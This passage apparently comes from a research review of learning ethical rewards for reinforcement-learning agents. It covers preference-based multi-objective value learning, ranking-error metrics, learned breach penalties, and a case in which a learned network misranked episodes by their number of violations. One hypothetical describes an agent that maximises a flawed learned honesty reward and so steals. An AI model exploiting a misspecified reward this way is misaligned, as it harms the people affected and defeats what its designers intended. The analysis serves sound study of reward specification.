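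Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) use comparisons alone in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that rewards learned from demonstrations may only separate the best behaviour from the rest, without ranking the worse options correctly. In their method, people compare pairs of behaviours, once for each value and once overall. The algorithm then learns one shared reward for each value, groups people with similar priorities, and trains a policy for each group.

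The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. This is plausible for some values in medicine, which is the paper's example, but less so for fairness, since people often disagree about what is fair. The method also represents each person's priorities as a weighted sum, with no proof that the learned weights exceed the threshold for a strict ranking.

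Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure the error in a learned reward as the share of pairs that it ranks differently from people. A low error on this measure doesn't guarantee good behaviour. For example, 100 recorded shopping trips form 4,950 pairs. Suppose the learned reward for honesty ranks the one trip with a theft first instead of last, and all the others correctly. It gets only 99 pairs wrong, or 2%, but an agent that maximises this reward will steal.

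Learned rewards also fit poorly with the group's zero-penalty definition. A neural network trained to predict breaches might give an ordinary step down the aisle a penalty of 0.001 instead of exactly 0. Every policy would then incur some penalty, so none would count as ethical and the theorem's existence condition would fail. If the designer ranks the policies by total penalty instead, tiny prediction errors determine which one is best. Rounding small penalties to 0 would help, but the designer would have to choose the cutoff.

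Singh and colleagues give an example of how learned ethical judgements can fail. They trained a neural network on comparisons they generated from a written rule, so they could check its answers. For the dilemma about distant enemies, no episode in the training data had more than one violation. At a high return, the network gave an episode with three violations a score of −21.9 and an episode with one violation a score of −26.2, so it ranked the worse episode higher. An agent trained on these scores earned about 1.5 points less than one trained on the written rule and was no safer. In the other two dilemmas, where the data included episodes with up to 11 and 26 violations, the network ranked episodes correctly.
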